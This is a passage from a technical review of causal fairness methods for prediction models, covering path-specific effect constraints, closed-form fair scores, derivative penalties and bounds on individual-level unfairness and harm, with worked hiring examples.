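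Part of the loss comes from the averaging. The unconstrained model used all the features, while the constrained one predicted from sex, age and nationality alone, without education, occupation or working hours. Nabi and Shpitser did not report the accuracy of an unconstrained model with only those three features, so it is unclear how much of the ten-point drop the constraint itself caused. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points in the COMPAS experiment, which needed no averaging. As in the hiring example, the constrained model also gives different predictions to men and women of the same age and nationality, whatever their qualifications.

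A defender of FIO could reply that accuracy is the wrong measure, because the recorded incomes come from the unfair world, and a woman with a low recorded income might have a high one in the fair world. This is consistent with the method's aims, but nobody has data from the fair world to test the predictions against, and the bank would be lending to people with their actual incomes. At the very least, the experiment gives no evidence that the constrained model keeps useful information about who can repay a loan. A measure of how well the model ranks applicants would have been more informative, since the rule that predicts a low income for everybody cannot rank them.

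Ding and colleagues object more broadly to the Adult data, which more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used by 2021. The income threshold of $50,000 was nearly twice the median of $26,000. It lay at the 89th percentile for women and the 88th for Black people, so the large majority of both groups fall into the low-income class and their outcomes are unusually easy to predict. An ordinary logistic regression predicts the correct class for 85% of people overall but for 92.7% of women.

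The threshold also affects how much accuracy a model appears to lose when it is made fair. Ding and colleagues reconstructed the data with exact incomes and tried thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000 with three methods for equalising the rates at which a model predicts high incomes for different groups. The methods reduced accuracy much more at a threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000. Ding and colleagues did not test FIO, but its results on these data could be just as sensitive to the threshold.

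"Retiring Adult: New Datasets for Fair Machine Learning" provides replacement datasets from a much larger census survey. The one most similar to Adult has about 1.66 million records. On that dataset, always predicting the more common class is right 63.1% of the time, while a standard machine-learning model is right 79.7% of the time, so repeating the experiment there would show more clearly how much predictive information a constrained model retains. The effects of the methods tested in the paper also varied considerably between states, so a result from one population may not hold in another.

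## Later algorithms for the constrained predictor

The original version of FIO requires a difficult constrained optimisation, followed by averaging that discards information such as an applicant's test result. In the published version of *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2022), Nabi and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem. They rewrite the outcome regression so that the unfair effect is a single coefficient, and they let the fit change the weights of people with different baseline features.

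Their method also changes the setting by fitting one model to past and new applicants together and treating the new applicants' outcomes as missing data. This assumes that new applicants come from the same population as past ones, and the firm has to refit the model whenever someone applies. An applicant's score can therefore depend a little on who else has applied.

### Making the unfair effect a coefficient

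In a linear regression, the direct effect is a single coefficient only if sex does not interact with the test result. Nabi and colleagues restore the simple case by splitting the outcome regression $\mu(a, m, c)$ differently. Let

$$f(a, m, c) = \mu(a, m, c) - \mu(a, 0, 0)$$

be the part of the score that varies with the test result and the baseline features, and let $\bar f(a)$ be its average when everyone has the test results of women:

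$$\bar f(a) = \sum_{c,m} f(a, m, c)\, p(m \mid 0, c)\, p(c)$$

Then one can write the regression as

$$\mu(a, m, c) = f(a, m, c) - \bar f(a) + w_0 + w_a a$$

The first two terms cancel on average under women's test results. This leaves $w_0 = \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$ for women and $w_0 + w_a = \mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(0))]$ for men. So $w_a$ is the direct effect, and removing it means fitting the model with $w_a = 0$.

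In the hiring example, passing the test adds 0.4 to a woman's score and 0.3 to a man's. With 40% of women passing, $\bar f$ is 0.16 for women and 0.12 for men, and the constants are $w_0 = 0.36$ and $w_a = 0.16$. A man who passes gets the correct score, $0.3 - 0.12 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.70$. Setting $w_a$ to zero and changing nothing else would give men 0.24 for failing and 0.54 for passing. The direct effect would then be $0.6 \times 0.04 - 0.4 \times 0.06 = 0$. An actual fit also re-estimates $f$ and $w_0$. The rewriting makes this search easier, and if the pass rates stay fixed, the fit arrives at the same fair distribution as before.

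The result covers any identified effect of a binary attribute, as long as the direct arrow is among the unfair pathways. For a graph like the construction firm's, with children as the first mediator and strength as the second, the paper's main text and appendix give different formulas. The appendix correctly uses each sex's own distribution of the number of children. The main text averages over men's distribution for both sexes, and with that formula $w_a$ would miss the effect through children.

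### Reweighting the baseline features

The original method gives each of the $n$ people in the sample the weight $1/n$ when it averages over baseline features. Nabi and colleagues let these weights vary, using a technique called empirical likelihood that treats every person's weight $p_i$ as a parameter to estimate. Let $\delta(c)$ be the direct effect among people with baseline features $c$. The fit then maximises the product of the weights and the usual likelihood, subject to

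$$\sum_i p_i = 1, \qquad \sum_i p_i\, \delta(c_i) = 0$$

For given values of $\delta$, the best weights are

$$p_i = \frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \lambda\, \delta(c_i)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the second condition hold. If the average effect is positive, people in groups with a positive effect lose weight and people in groups with a negative effect gain it.

Suppose half the applicants are young and half are older, and being a man adds 0.2 to the score of young applicants and subtracts 0.1 from the score of older ones. The average direct effect is 0.05. With $\lambda = 2.5$, each young applicant's weight falls from $1/n$ to $2/(3n)$, and each older applicant's rises from $1/n$ to $4/(3n)$. The weighted average effect becomes $\frac{1}{3} \times 0.2 - \frac{2}{3} \times 0.1 = 0$ without changing anyone's score.

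The constraint therefore holds in the reweighted population, in which only a third of applicants are young. Among the real applicants, the average effect is still 0.05. If the effect has the same sign for everyone, weights alone cannot satisfy the constraint, and the fit has to change the scores too. The fit generally changes both weights and scores, relying more on whichever change fits the data better.

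The firm scores real applicants, so meeting the constraint under a different mix of ages does not help the women among them, even if one counts the reweighted population as part of Nabi and Shpitser's "fair world", where the constraint was always meant to hold. Anyone using the method should at least recompute the average of $\delta(c_i)$ with equal weights after fitting.

A third method combines the two ideas. It computes the effects with the current weights, updates the weights, refits the model with $w_a = 0$, and repeats these steps until convergence. Nabi and colleagues call this procedure "somewhat heuristic".

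They compared the methods on the simulated data described earlier, with a tolerance of ±0.05. The results are averages over 100 repetitions:

| Method | Reported direct effect | KL divergence | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.19 | 6.997 | 0.999 |
| Original | 0.05 | 7.321 | 3.497 |
| Rewritten | 0.00 | 7.220 | 3.377 |
| Reweighted | 0.02 | 7.181 | 1.166 |
| Rewritten and reweighted | 0.00 | 7.225 | 1.569 |

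(The divergences are larger than in the earlier comparison because they now include the distribution of the baseline feature.)

Rewriting hardly improves the predictions, because this method still averages over the mediator. But the rewritten fit is closer to the data than the original fit, even though it meets a stricter requirement, an effect of zero. This could not happen if both searches had found the best solution for the same models and data, which suggests that the original search works badly.

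The reweighted method predicts almost as well as the unconstrained model. A second simulation, with two mediators and an unfair effect of 2.39, gave a similar result, with errors of 2.48 for the original method, 1.91 for the rewritten one and 1.13 for the reweighted one. Nabi and colleagues attribute the improvement to using all the information in the data, but part of it must have another source. Their equations for the first simulation imply a positive direct effect for about 88% of people and a negative one for the rest, so the fit can bring the reported average towards zero by giving more weight to people with a negative effect. Nabi and colleagues do not report the effect in the real population, but the next approach makes it possible to calculate a lower limit.

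### A closed-form solution

In *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models* (2024), Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues look directly for the scores that predict best among those that satisfy the constraint. They use the method of Lagrange multipliers, which adds the constraint, multiplied by an unknown number $\lambda$, to the quantity they minimise. Nabi and Benkeser extended the approach to general path-specific effects.

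For squared error the derivation is short. Call each combination of sex, test result and baseline features a profile $z$, with share $p(z)$ of the population. Let $\mu(z)$ be the original score, which is the average outcome for that profile, and $h(z)$ the new score. Replacing $\mu$ with $h$ raises the mean squared error by

$$\sum_z p(z)\,\{h(z) - \mu(z)\}^2$$

The direct effect of the new scores is a weighted sum of them, $\sum_z p(z)\, \kappa(z)\, h(z)$, with

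$$\kappa(a, m, c) = \frac{2a - 1}{p(a \mid c)} \cdot \frac{p(m \mid 0, c)}{p(m \mid a, c)}$$

This is the gradient of the constraint, which measures how much changing one profile's score changes the direct effect, relative to how common the profile is. It is negative for women, because raising their scores lowers the effect, and positive for men.

Now add $\lambda$ times the direct effect to the increase in error and set the derivative with respect to each $h(z)$ to zero:

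$$2\{h(z) - \mu(z)\} + \lambda\, \kappa(z) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \quad h(z) = \mu(z) - \tfrac{1}{2} \lambda\, \kappa(z)$$

If the original effect is $\Delta$, the effect of these new scores is $\Delta - \frac{1}{2} \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\kappa^2]$. This is zero when $\lambda = 2\Delta / \mathbb{E}[\kappa^2]$, which gives the fair score

$$\mu^*(z) = \mu(z) - \Delta\, \frac{\kappa(z)}{\mathbb{E}[\kappa^2]}$$

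In words, the fair score is the original score minus the effect times the gradient, divided by the gradient's mean square.

In the hiring example with equal numbers of men and women, the gradient is $-1/0.5 = -2$ for every woman. For men it is $2 \times 0.6/0.3 = 4$ if they fail and $2 \times 0.4/0.7 = 1.143$ if they pass. The gradient's mean square is $0.5 \times 4 + 0.15 \times 16 + 0.35 \times 1.306 = 4.857$. The direct effect is 0.16.

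| Applicants | Share | Gradient | Original score | Change | Fair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who fail | 30% | −2 | 0.20 | +0.066 | 0.266 |
| Women who pass | 20% | −2 | 0.60 | +0.066 | 0.666 |
| Men who fail | 15% | 4 | 0.40 | −0.132 | 0.268 |
| Men who pass | 35% | 1.143 | 0.70 | −0.038 | 0.662 |

Every applicant's own test result now counts, unlike under the original method with the plug-in estimator.

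The mean squared change in the scores is $\Delta^2 / \mathbb{E}[\kappa^2] = 0.0256/4.857 \approx 0.0053$. To four decimal places, the scores change by the same amount under the model that ignores sex, so the optimal solution again has practically no advantage.

The correction increases prediction error in proportion to the square of the effect removed, so halving the effect adds only a quarter as much error as removing it entirely. With a tolerance $\epsilon$ smaller than $\Delta$, the formula uses $\Delta - \epsilon$ in place of $\Delta$. If the original effect is already within the tolerance, the scores stay as they are. In the simulations in Nabi and colleagues' 2024 paper, the total effect was about −1.27, and the procedure returned the original model once the tolerance exceeded that size.

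### What the reweighted method leaves in place

The same formula gives the smallest increase in mean squared error for any predictor that removes the effect in the real population. For the first simulation in the 2022 paper, the published equations imply that $\mathbb{E}[\kappa^2]$ is about 5.2. Removing an effect of 2.19 must therefore add at least $2.19^2/5.2 \approx 0.9$ to that error, for a total of about 1.9.

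The errors of the reweighted method (1.17) and the combined method (1.57) are both below that limit, so neither can have removed the effect among the people it scores. The reweighted method's mean squared change of 0.17 can reduce the direct effect by at most $\sqrt{0.17 \times 5.2} \approx 0.94$. Its predictions must still have an average direct effect of at least 1.2 in the real population, although the reported value is 0.02. For the combined method, the minimum is about 0.4. By the same calculation, at least 1.5 of the original effect of 2.39 remains in the simulation with two mediators.

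The calculation also shows how much error the averaging adds. In the first simulation, the best possible predictor that ignores the protected attribute would have an error of about 2.7, and the original and rewritten methods both do worse. Ignoring the attribute is itself much worse than the optimum of 1.9, unlike in the hiring example. The direct effect in the simulation varies widely between people and even changes sign, so requiring it to average zero is much weaker than requiring it to be zero for everyone.

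### Who bears the correction

The adjustments for squared error always average zero. Adding the same constant to everyone's score doesn't change the direct effect, so the gradient averages zero, and the adjustments are a multiple of the gradient. Nabi and Benkeser also give a more intuitive reason. If an adjustment had a non-zero average, subtracting that average would improve the predictions without affecting fairness.

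Some scores must therefore rise while others fall. In the hiring example, women gain 0.066 each and men lose 0.066 on average. Giving everyone the scores women used to get would also remove the direct effect, but it would lower the average score by 0.065, and the mean squared change would be 0.0095, nearly twice the minimum.

How much an individual's score moves depends on how rare the profile is, which is why men who fail again lose the most. Suppose instead that only 1% of men failed and everything else stayed the same. The gradient for men who fail rises to 120 and its mean square to about 74. The new scores are:

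| Applicants | Share | Original score | Fair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who fail | 30% | 0.20 | 0.204 |
| Women who pass | 20% | 0.60 | 0.604 |
| Men who fail | 0.5% | 0.40 | 0.142 |
| Men who pass | 49.5% | 0.70 | 0.698 |

Nearly all of the correction falls on men who fail, who make up one in 200 applicants. Men who pass still score 0.09 more than women who pass, and the method offsets this by giving men who fail 0.06 less than women who fail. The average direct effect is exactly zero, and women's scores hardly change.

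Nabi and Benkeser call this a "blessing of positivity violations", since a near-violation of the positivity assumption lets the predictor satisfy the constraint with little loss of predictive performance. They also note that the correction falls mostly on certain groups, and they advise checking which groups those are and considering constraints that hold separately for people with different features. The benefit is also doubtful on statistical grounds. If the true share of men who fail were 2% rather than 1%, the correct gradient would be 60 rather than 120, and the two are hard to tell apart reliably in a sample with few such men. The paper's large-sample guarantees assume a bounded gradient.

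The correction can create unequal treatment where the original effect was uniform. In one of Nabi and Benkeser's examples, belonging to group 1 raises the predicted outcome by 0.75 for everyone, and the aim is to remove this total effect. A baseline feature $C$ ranges evenly from −2 to 2, and people with higher values are more likely to belong to group 1. Their formula still predicts about 0.22 more for group 1 than for group 0 at $C = 0$, but about 0.52 less at either end of the range. The mean squared change is 0.100. Ignoring the group altogether would increase this by 7%, to 0.107, but would treat everyone with the same $C$ alike, and most people would surely accept that trade-off.

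Changing which pathways count as unfair can shift the whole adjustment onto one group. If the direct arrow is fair and only the route through the mediator is unfair, the gradient is zero for everyone with $A = 1$, so only the other group's scores change. In the hiring example, suppose only the route through the strength test is unfair. The gradient is then −1 for women who fail and 1.5 for women who pass, and the effect is 0.12. The solution gives every woman 0.36 and leaves men at 0.40 and 0.70. A woman who passed the test drops from 0.60 to 0.36, even though the constraint is meant to protect women from the test. This happens because the criterion here holds sex at female and measures only whether women's scores depend on the test. Using men as the baseline group would change the men's scores instead.

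### Scores that are probabilities

The squared-error formula can produce impossible probabilities. In the example where 1% of men fail, suppose the scores were 0.1 for women who fail, 0.5 for women who pass, 0.2 for men who fail and 0.8 for men who pass. The fair score of a man who fails would then be −0.09.

For binary outcomes one can minimise the cross-entropy instead, which is the average of $-\log h$ for people whose outcome is 1 and of $-\log(1 - h)$ for the rest. Minimising it is the same as maximising the likelihood. The condition for each profile becomes

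$$\frac{h(z) - \mu(z)}{h(z)\{1 - h(z)\}} + \lambda\, \kappa(z) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \quad h(z) = \mu(z) - \lambda\, \kappa(z)\, h(z)\{1 - h(z)\}$$

The adjustment now also depends on $h(1 - h)$, which is largest at 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1. Scores near the ends of the scale therefore move less, and none can leave it. Since $h$ appears on both sides, one has to solve a quadratic equation. With $k = \lambda\, \kappa(z)$, its only solution between 0 and 1 is

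$$h(z) = \frac{1 + k - \sqrt{(1 + k)^2 - 4k\, \mu(z)}}{2k}$$

No formula gives $\lambda$, so the analyst tries a grid of values and keeps the one that brings the effect closest to zero. (The version of the solution printed by Nabi and Benkeser has the wrong sign before the square root for people with $A = 0$ and would give women negative scores. The earlier paper with Hejazi has it right.)

In the hiring example, $\lambda$ is about 0.162, and the scores are the hiring rates of the fair distribution $p^*$ from the original method, but the firm now uses them directly to score new applicants. The adjustments no longer average exactly zero, but here they lower the average score by less than 0.001.

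Nabi and Benkeser found that if one minimises the cross-entropy but measures the unfair effect as an average difference in log odds, the factors $h(1 - h)$ cancel and the solution is again the original score minus a multiple of $\kappa$. One still has to find the multiple by grid search, within limits that keep all the scores between 0 and 1.

### Estimating the adjustment

In practice the firm has to estimate the original scores, the effect and the gradient. It can fit the original model with any machine-learning method, estimate $p(a \mid c)$ and $p(m \mid a, c)$ separately, and then adjust the scores. This avoids constrained training and the refitting that the 2022 method needs for every new applicant. But the adjustment depends on each applicant's sex, so the firm has to know it, and an employer may not want, or be allowed, to use sex this way.

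The choice of effect estimator matters here too, but Nabi and Shpitser's advice to avoid relying on the outcome model no longer holds. Nabi and Benkeser prove that, even if the outcome model is wrong, the adjusted scores satisfy the constraint in large samples, provided the gradient is correct and the estimated effect is the effect on that model's own output.

In the earlier example, the model wrongly gives every man 0.5. The direct effect on its output is $0.50 - 0.36 = 0.14$, which the plug-in estimator finds and the adjustment removes exactly. The triply robust estimator gives 0.16, the effect in the firm's records, and subtracting it leaves an effect of −0.02. Removing discrimination from a model's output therefore requires measuring it in that output. The outcome model must still be correct for the predictions to reach the lowest possible error.

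Their simulations agree with this. They generated 1,000 datasets at each of five sample sizes from 100 to 1,600, with an unfair effect of about 0.96 through the direct arrow and one of two mediators. They calculated the true unfair effect on the adjusted scores using a million more records. With correct models, all the estimators brought the effect close to zero in large samples, though IPW was less accurate and more variable in small ones. When the outcome model left out an important interaction, the plug-in estimator and a version of the mixed estimator still removed the effect, but IPW did not. The triply robust estimator seemed to settle at a value above zero, though this was less clear.

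In another simulation, with 100 baseline features of which only five mattered, they fitted the models with LASSO, a form of regression that drops unhelpful features. They expected the triply robust estimator to do best in small samples, but the plug-in and mixed estimators did better at prediction and at removing the effect.

### Tuning derivatives

All these methods compare two values of the protected attribute, which is awkward for a continuous attribute such as age. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) constrains derivatives instead. If the direct arrow from age to the score is unfair, the derivative of the score with respect to age must be zero for every combination of inputs, which is much stricter than requiring a zero average.

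Leaving age out of the model would meet the first requirement. The second requirement, which is new, is that the score respond to each legitimate feature exactly as the outcome does in the data. Without it, other features can act as proxies for the missing attribute. In one simulation, the outcome is $-X + Z + W$ plus noise, where $X$ is the protected attribute and is correlated with both $Z$ and $W$. A neural network under the first requirement alone lowered the coefficients of $Z$ and $W$ from about 1 to about 0.5. The hiring example has the same problem in the other direction, since dropping sex made the test count for more among men.

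The two requirements are not always compatible. Edström and colleagues prove that, for an unfair direct arrow from $X$ and a legitimate feature $W$, a predictor can meet both if and only if

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial w\, \partial x}\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, w, \ldots] = 0$$

so $X$ and $W$ must not interact. The hiring example fails the equivalent condition for binary features, because passing is worth more to women than to men and a score that ignores sex can't reproduce both values. Edström and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is a strong one in practice.

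Their algorithm therefore allows a compromise. It first trains an ordinary neural network $\hat\mu$ and then continues training a copy $h$ of it to minimise a sum of three terms:

$$\text{distance}(h, \hat\mu) + \lambda_1 \left\| \frac{\partial h}{\partial x} \right\|_1 + \lambda_2 \left\| \frac{\partial h}{\partial w} - \frac{\partial \hat\mu}{\partial w} \right\|_1$$

The first term keeps the predictions close to those of the original network, the second penalises the unfair derivatives, and the third penalises changes in the legitimate ones. The double bars stand for a sum of absolute values. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ determine which requirement takes priority when they conflict.

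In a simulation with no interactions, increasing both weights reduced both kinds of error. In another simulation, the outcome was the product $X \cdot Z \cdot W$ plus noise. There, as the theorem predicts, reducing the unfair derivative no longer brought the legitimate derivatives closer to their true values.

Edström and colleagues also applied the method to the COMPAS data, with race, sex and age all protected at once. They treated the direct arrows from these attributes to reoffending as unfair and the routes through prior offences and the seriousness of the charge as fair. The results are averages over 1,000 random resamplings of the data:

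| Model | Accuracy | Size of unfair derivatives | Change in legitimate derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 69% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| $\lambda_1 = 10$, $\lambda_2 = 10$ | 66% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| $\lambda_1 = 10$, $\lambda_2 = 1$ | 65% | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| $\lambda_1 = 10$, $\lambda_2 = 0$ | 64% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Attributes replaced by a typical value | 63% | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The intervals for the accuracy of the four fair models overlap, so their order may be due to chance. The differences in the last column are much clearer, with 95% intervals of 0.03 to 0.07 with equal weights and 0.27 to 0.49 without the third term. The reoffending rate in these data is 47%, which suggests that the data include the surplus reoffenders from ProPublica's file.

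Derivatives are less suitable for binary attributes because a network's output can be flat at 0 and 1 and still rise between them. With equal weights, the derivative for race fell to 0.02, but changing a defendant's recorded race still moved the score by 0.08 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.29 in the unconstrained model. For such attributes, Edström and colleagues recommend directly penalising the difference between the two scores.

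The basic algorithm also covers only unfair direct arrows. For an unfair route through a mediator, they suggest predicting the mediator from features other than the protected attribute and using the prediction in place of the real value. The construction firm would replace each applicant's number of children with the number predicted from, say, age. This removes the influence of sex along this route but can discard useful information, as can dropping the number of children altogether.

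## What a zero average leaves open for individuals

A mean path-specific effect of zero can hide large effects of opposite sign. Keep the pass rates in the hiring example, 40% for women and 70% for men, and change the scores:

| | Women | Men | Effect of being a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after failing | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Score after passing | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

With women as the baseline group, the direct effect is

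$$0.6 \times 0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0$$

The model already meets the criterion, so FIO changes nothing. But a woman who passes the strength test scores 0.3 more than a man who passes, and a woman who fails scores 0.2 less than a man who fails. This is Chikahara and colleagues' main objection to FIO. The unfair effect may be strongly positive for some people and strongly negative for others, which is serious discrimination against them. FIO can even create such a pattern, since its corrections raise some scores and lower others.

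Taking men as the baseline group exposes the problem, because the average effect is then 0.15. Let $x$ be the effect of being a man after failing the test and $y$ the effect after passing. If a firm required the average effect to be zero under both baselines, the constraints would be $0.6x + 0.4y = 0$ and $0.3x + 0.7y = 0$. Only $x = y = 0$ satisfies both, so the firm could not hide an effect behind a zero average in this example. If the test had three possible results, nonzero effects could satisfy both constraints, because two equations don't determine three effects.

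### From everyone to each person

There are two intermediate requirements between a zero average and a guarantee for each person:

| The unfair effect is zero | Formal requirement | Identified under FIO's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| on average over everyone | $\mathbb{E}[Y(1,0;\pi) - Y(0)] = 0$ | yes |
| on average among people with the same baseline features | $\mathbb{E}[Y(1,0;\pi) - Y(0) \mid c] = 0$ for every $c$ | yes |
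| on average among people with identical features | $\mathbb{E}[Y(1,0;\pi) - Y(0) \mid a, m, c] = 0$ for every $a$, $m$, $c$ | generally not |
| for each person | $Y(1,0;\pi) = Y(0)$ with probability 1 | generally not |

Each requirement implies the ones above it. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) sets out a hierarchy of this kind, which also includes averages among just women or just men. Papers use the term "individual-level fairness" for both of the last two requirements.

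None of these requirements implies the ones below it. If being a man adds 0.1 to the scores of young applicants and subtracts 0.1 from the scores of an equal number of older ones, the average effect over everyone is zero, but the average within each age group is not. The hiring example has no baseline features, so the first two requirements are the same. The scores above meet both, but the average effect is not zero among women with the same test result.

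The average effect of a protected attribute can also be zero among people with identical recorded features even when the attribute decides every case. Suppose the firm randomly assigns applicants to two hiring managers. One hires every man and no women, and the other does the reverse. Half the applicants of each sex get the job whatever their test result, so the average effect of sex is zero for every combination of recorded features. Yet each applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different. The discrimination would be obvious if the firm's records showed which manager handled each application.

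Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, cover most earlier causal criteria with a single definition, in which the analyst chooses a set of pathways and a set of features to hold fixed. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains that holding all the features fixed and counting every pathway as unfair gives counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Plečko and Bareinboim find the original definition of counterfactual fairness ambiguous. Its formula conditions on a person's features, which suggests an average over similar people, but Kusner and colleagues emphasise that they mean a single individual. The two-manager firm meets the criterion if it concerns the average over similar people, but not if it concerns each individual.

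### Why the stronger effects are not identified

The mediation formula gives the effect for a group with the same baseline features $c$ if one skips the last step, averaging over $c$. A firm could therefore constrain the effect separately for each age group without new causal assumptions, although it would need more data.

Effects are generally not identified once one also holds fixed a feature that the protected attribute influences. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that this is true even with a fully known graph, except in degenerate cases such as a graph with no unfair pathway. These effects depend on how a person's two potential values are related, and nobody can observe both.

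The hiring example shows how much this matters. A woman's recorded test result is $M(0)$, so the direct effect on her score is 0.2 if she failed and −0.3 if she passed. A man's recorded result is $M(1)$, and the effect on his score depends on the result he would have had as a woman. There are four types of people: those who would pass as either sex, those who would pass only as a man, those who would pass only as a woman, and those who would always fail. The pass rates give two equations:

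$$\text{always pass} + \text{pass only as a woman} = 0.4$$

$$\text{always pass} + \text{pass only as a man} = 0.7$$

The share who always pass can then be anything from 0.1 to 0.4. Among the men who passed, between 14% and 57% would also have passed as women. The average direct effect for these men lies between −0.09 and 0.13, so even its sign is unknown. If nobody would pass only as a woman, the effect is −0.09, but the data cannot confirm that assumption.

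Wu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. They give every variable a set of types, one for each way it could respond to its causes, and treat the share of each type as unknown. A linear program then finds the largest and smallest effects compatible with the data, which are the tightest possible bounds. The number of types grows extremely fast with the number of causes. A binary variable has four types with one binary cause, 256 with three, and more than four billion with five. They reduce the computation by including only the types responsible for the lack of identification. Their method measures unfairness, and they leave training a fair predictor to future work.

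If the route through the number of children is also unfair, the problem extends to women. For a woman with two children, one would need to know how many she would have had as a man, but the data show only how many children men of her age have.

Sometimes we can be sure that an effect is zero even though we could not estimate it if it were nonzero. For example, a model that ignores sex meets the strictest requirement for the direct arrow, whatever the shares of the four types.

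### The probability of individual unfairness

When the outcome is a yes-or-no decision, one can ask how many people would get a different answer. Chikahara and colleagues call this share the probability of individual unfairness (PIU):

$$\text{PIU} = P(Y(0) \ne Y(1,0;\pi))$$

A PIU of zero means that switching the protected attribute along the unfair pathways would change nobody's outcome.

The PIU is not identified, but two probabilities that are identified limit it. Let $\alpha = P(Y(0) = 1)$ and $\beta = P(Y(1,0;\pi) = 1)$, and let $p_{11}$ be the share of people whom the firm would hire in both situations. Then $\alpha - p_{11}$ would get the job only in the first situation and $\beta - p_{11}$ only in the second, so

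$$\text{PIU} = \alpha + \beta - 2p_{11}$$

The overlap $p_{11}$ can't be larger than the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It also can't be smaller than $\alpha + \beta - 1$ or than zero. Inserting these limits gives

$$|\alpha - \beta| \;\le\; \text{PIU} \;\le\; \min(\beta, 1 - \alpha) + \min(\alpha, 1 - \beta)$$

The lower bound is the size of the mean path-specific effect. FIO therefore reduces the smallest possible PIU to zero but does not constrain the largest. At $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the bounds are 0 and 1. The firm may hire the same half of the applicants in both situations, or opposite halves, as with the two managers.

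A zero average is more informative when the outcome is rare. If $\alpha = \beta$, the PIU is at most twice the smaller of $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$, so a firm that hires 2% of applicants has a PIU of at most 4%. But at 4%, everyone the firm hires would have got the job because of their sex, so we can infer little from a low PIU about the people who are hired.

### Using the features that the data do contain

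In the example with cancelling effects, treat each score as the probability that the firm hires the applicant. Then $\alpha = \beta = 0.4$, and the PIU lies between 0 and 0.8. One can narrow this range by computing the bounds separately for people who would fail and people who would pass as women:

| Test result as a woman | Share | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Lowest PIU | Highest PIU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
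| Fail | 60% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Pass | 40% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.72 |

The last two figures in the bottom row are weighted averages of the figures above them. At least 24% of people would get a different decision if the firm treated them as the other sex, even though the model satisfies FIO perfectly. This calculation needs only the assumptions that identify the direct effect, including cross-world independence.

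For a yes-or-no decision, averaging the absolute sizes of the individual effects, so that they cannot cancel, gives the PIU. Each person's effect is −1, 0 or 1, so its absolute size is 1 exactly when the decision changes. Chikahara and colleagues point out that one cannot estimate the PIU without the joint distribution of the two outcomes. One can estimate the average absolute size of the *group* effects, which here is $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.24$. This is again only the lower bound, because gains and losses can still cancel within each group.

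The rest of the range comes from chance in the decisions. Suppose the firm draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each applicant and hires those whose number is below their score. If an applicant's number would be the same whatever their sex, the PIU is 0.24. If the firm draws separate numbers for men and women, the PIU is 0.48, though every applicant's chances are the same as before. The second procedure is probably no more unfair. If all the scores were 0.5, separate draws would give a PIU of 0.5 even though nobody's chances depended on sex. Using the PIU would mean counting these chance differences as unfairness. The average effect, however, is the same for this firm as for the firm with two prejudiced managers, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

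### Counting only the people who lose

The PIU counts both people who would gain from the switch and people who would lose. A separate literature, mostly about medical treatments and public policy, counts only those who would lose. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies the fraction of people whom a change makes worse off, and argues that a change with zero average effect can still harm people. If half of a website's users click on a button both before and after a redesign, the redesign may have affected nobody, or the half who used to click may have stopped and the other half started.

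For binary outcomes, Kallus derives the tightest possible bounds on this fraction and shows how to narrow them with people's recorded features. He also proves that the fraction is identified exactly when, for almost every kind of person the change affects, the outcome is certain either with the change or without it. If no applicant over 50 would get the job as a woman, for instance, none could lose it by being treated as a man. Such cases are rare. When the average effect is zero, as many people gain as lose, so each group's share is half the PIU. In the hiring example, between 12% and 36% of people would lose the job if the firm treated them as men instead of women, and the same share would gain it.

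In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to direct and indirect pathways. They define direct harm as the share of people for whom $Y(1, M(0))$ is worse than $Y(0)$, and indirect harm as the share for whom $Y(1)$ is worse than $Y(1, M(0))$. They study interventions such as drugs and vouchers rather than protected attributes, but they use the same counterfactuals as FIO.

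Unlike average effects, these shares don't add up to the total. Suppose half the applicants would be hired as women, rejected if the firm treated them as men but they kept the strength they have as women, and hired if they also had the strength they would have as men. The other half would be rejected, hired and rejected in the same three cases. Being a man rather than a woman then changes nobody's final outcome, so a check on total harm would miss that half the applicants are harmed directly and the other half through strength.

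The bounds also work for outcomes measured on a scale. If 10% of people would score at most 50 in one situation and 30% would in another, at least 20% must score above 50 in the first and at most 50 in the second. The lower bound uses the threshold where this gap is largest, and the upper bound uses the largest gap in the opposite direction. Yan and colleagues calculate the gaps separately for people with different baseline features and then average them, which gives narrower bounds than comparing the whole population at once.

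In one simulation, the average direct effect was clearly positive, at 1.15, but 41% of people suffered direct harm. Even perfect knowledge of the data's distribution would only place that share between 22% and 45%. With samples of 5,000 people, the estimated bounds averaged about 16% and 46%. For indirect harm, the true share was 22%, but the bounds were 18% and 80% even with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

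They also reanalysed Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that offered housing vouchers at random to help low-income families move to less poor neighbourhoods. The outcome was adults' psychological distress, and the mediator was neighbourhood poverty:

| Harm | Estimated bounds | Range allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 32% to 46% | 27% to 54% |
| Through neighbourhood poverty | 4% to 94% | 0% to 97% |
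| Total | 34% to 48% | 31% to 52% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the vouchers harmed at least 27% of participants in ways unrelated to neighbourhood poverty, although earlier studies found that mental health improved on average.

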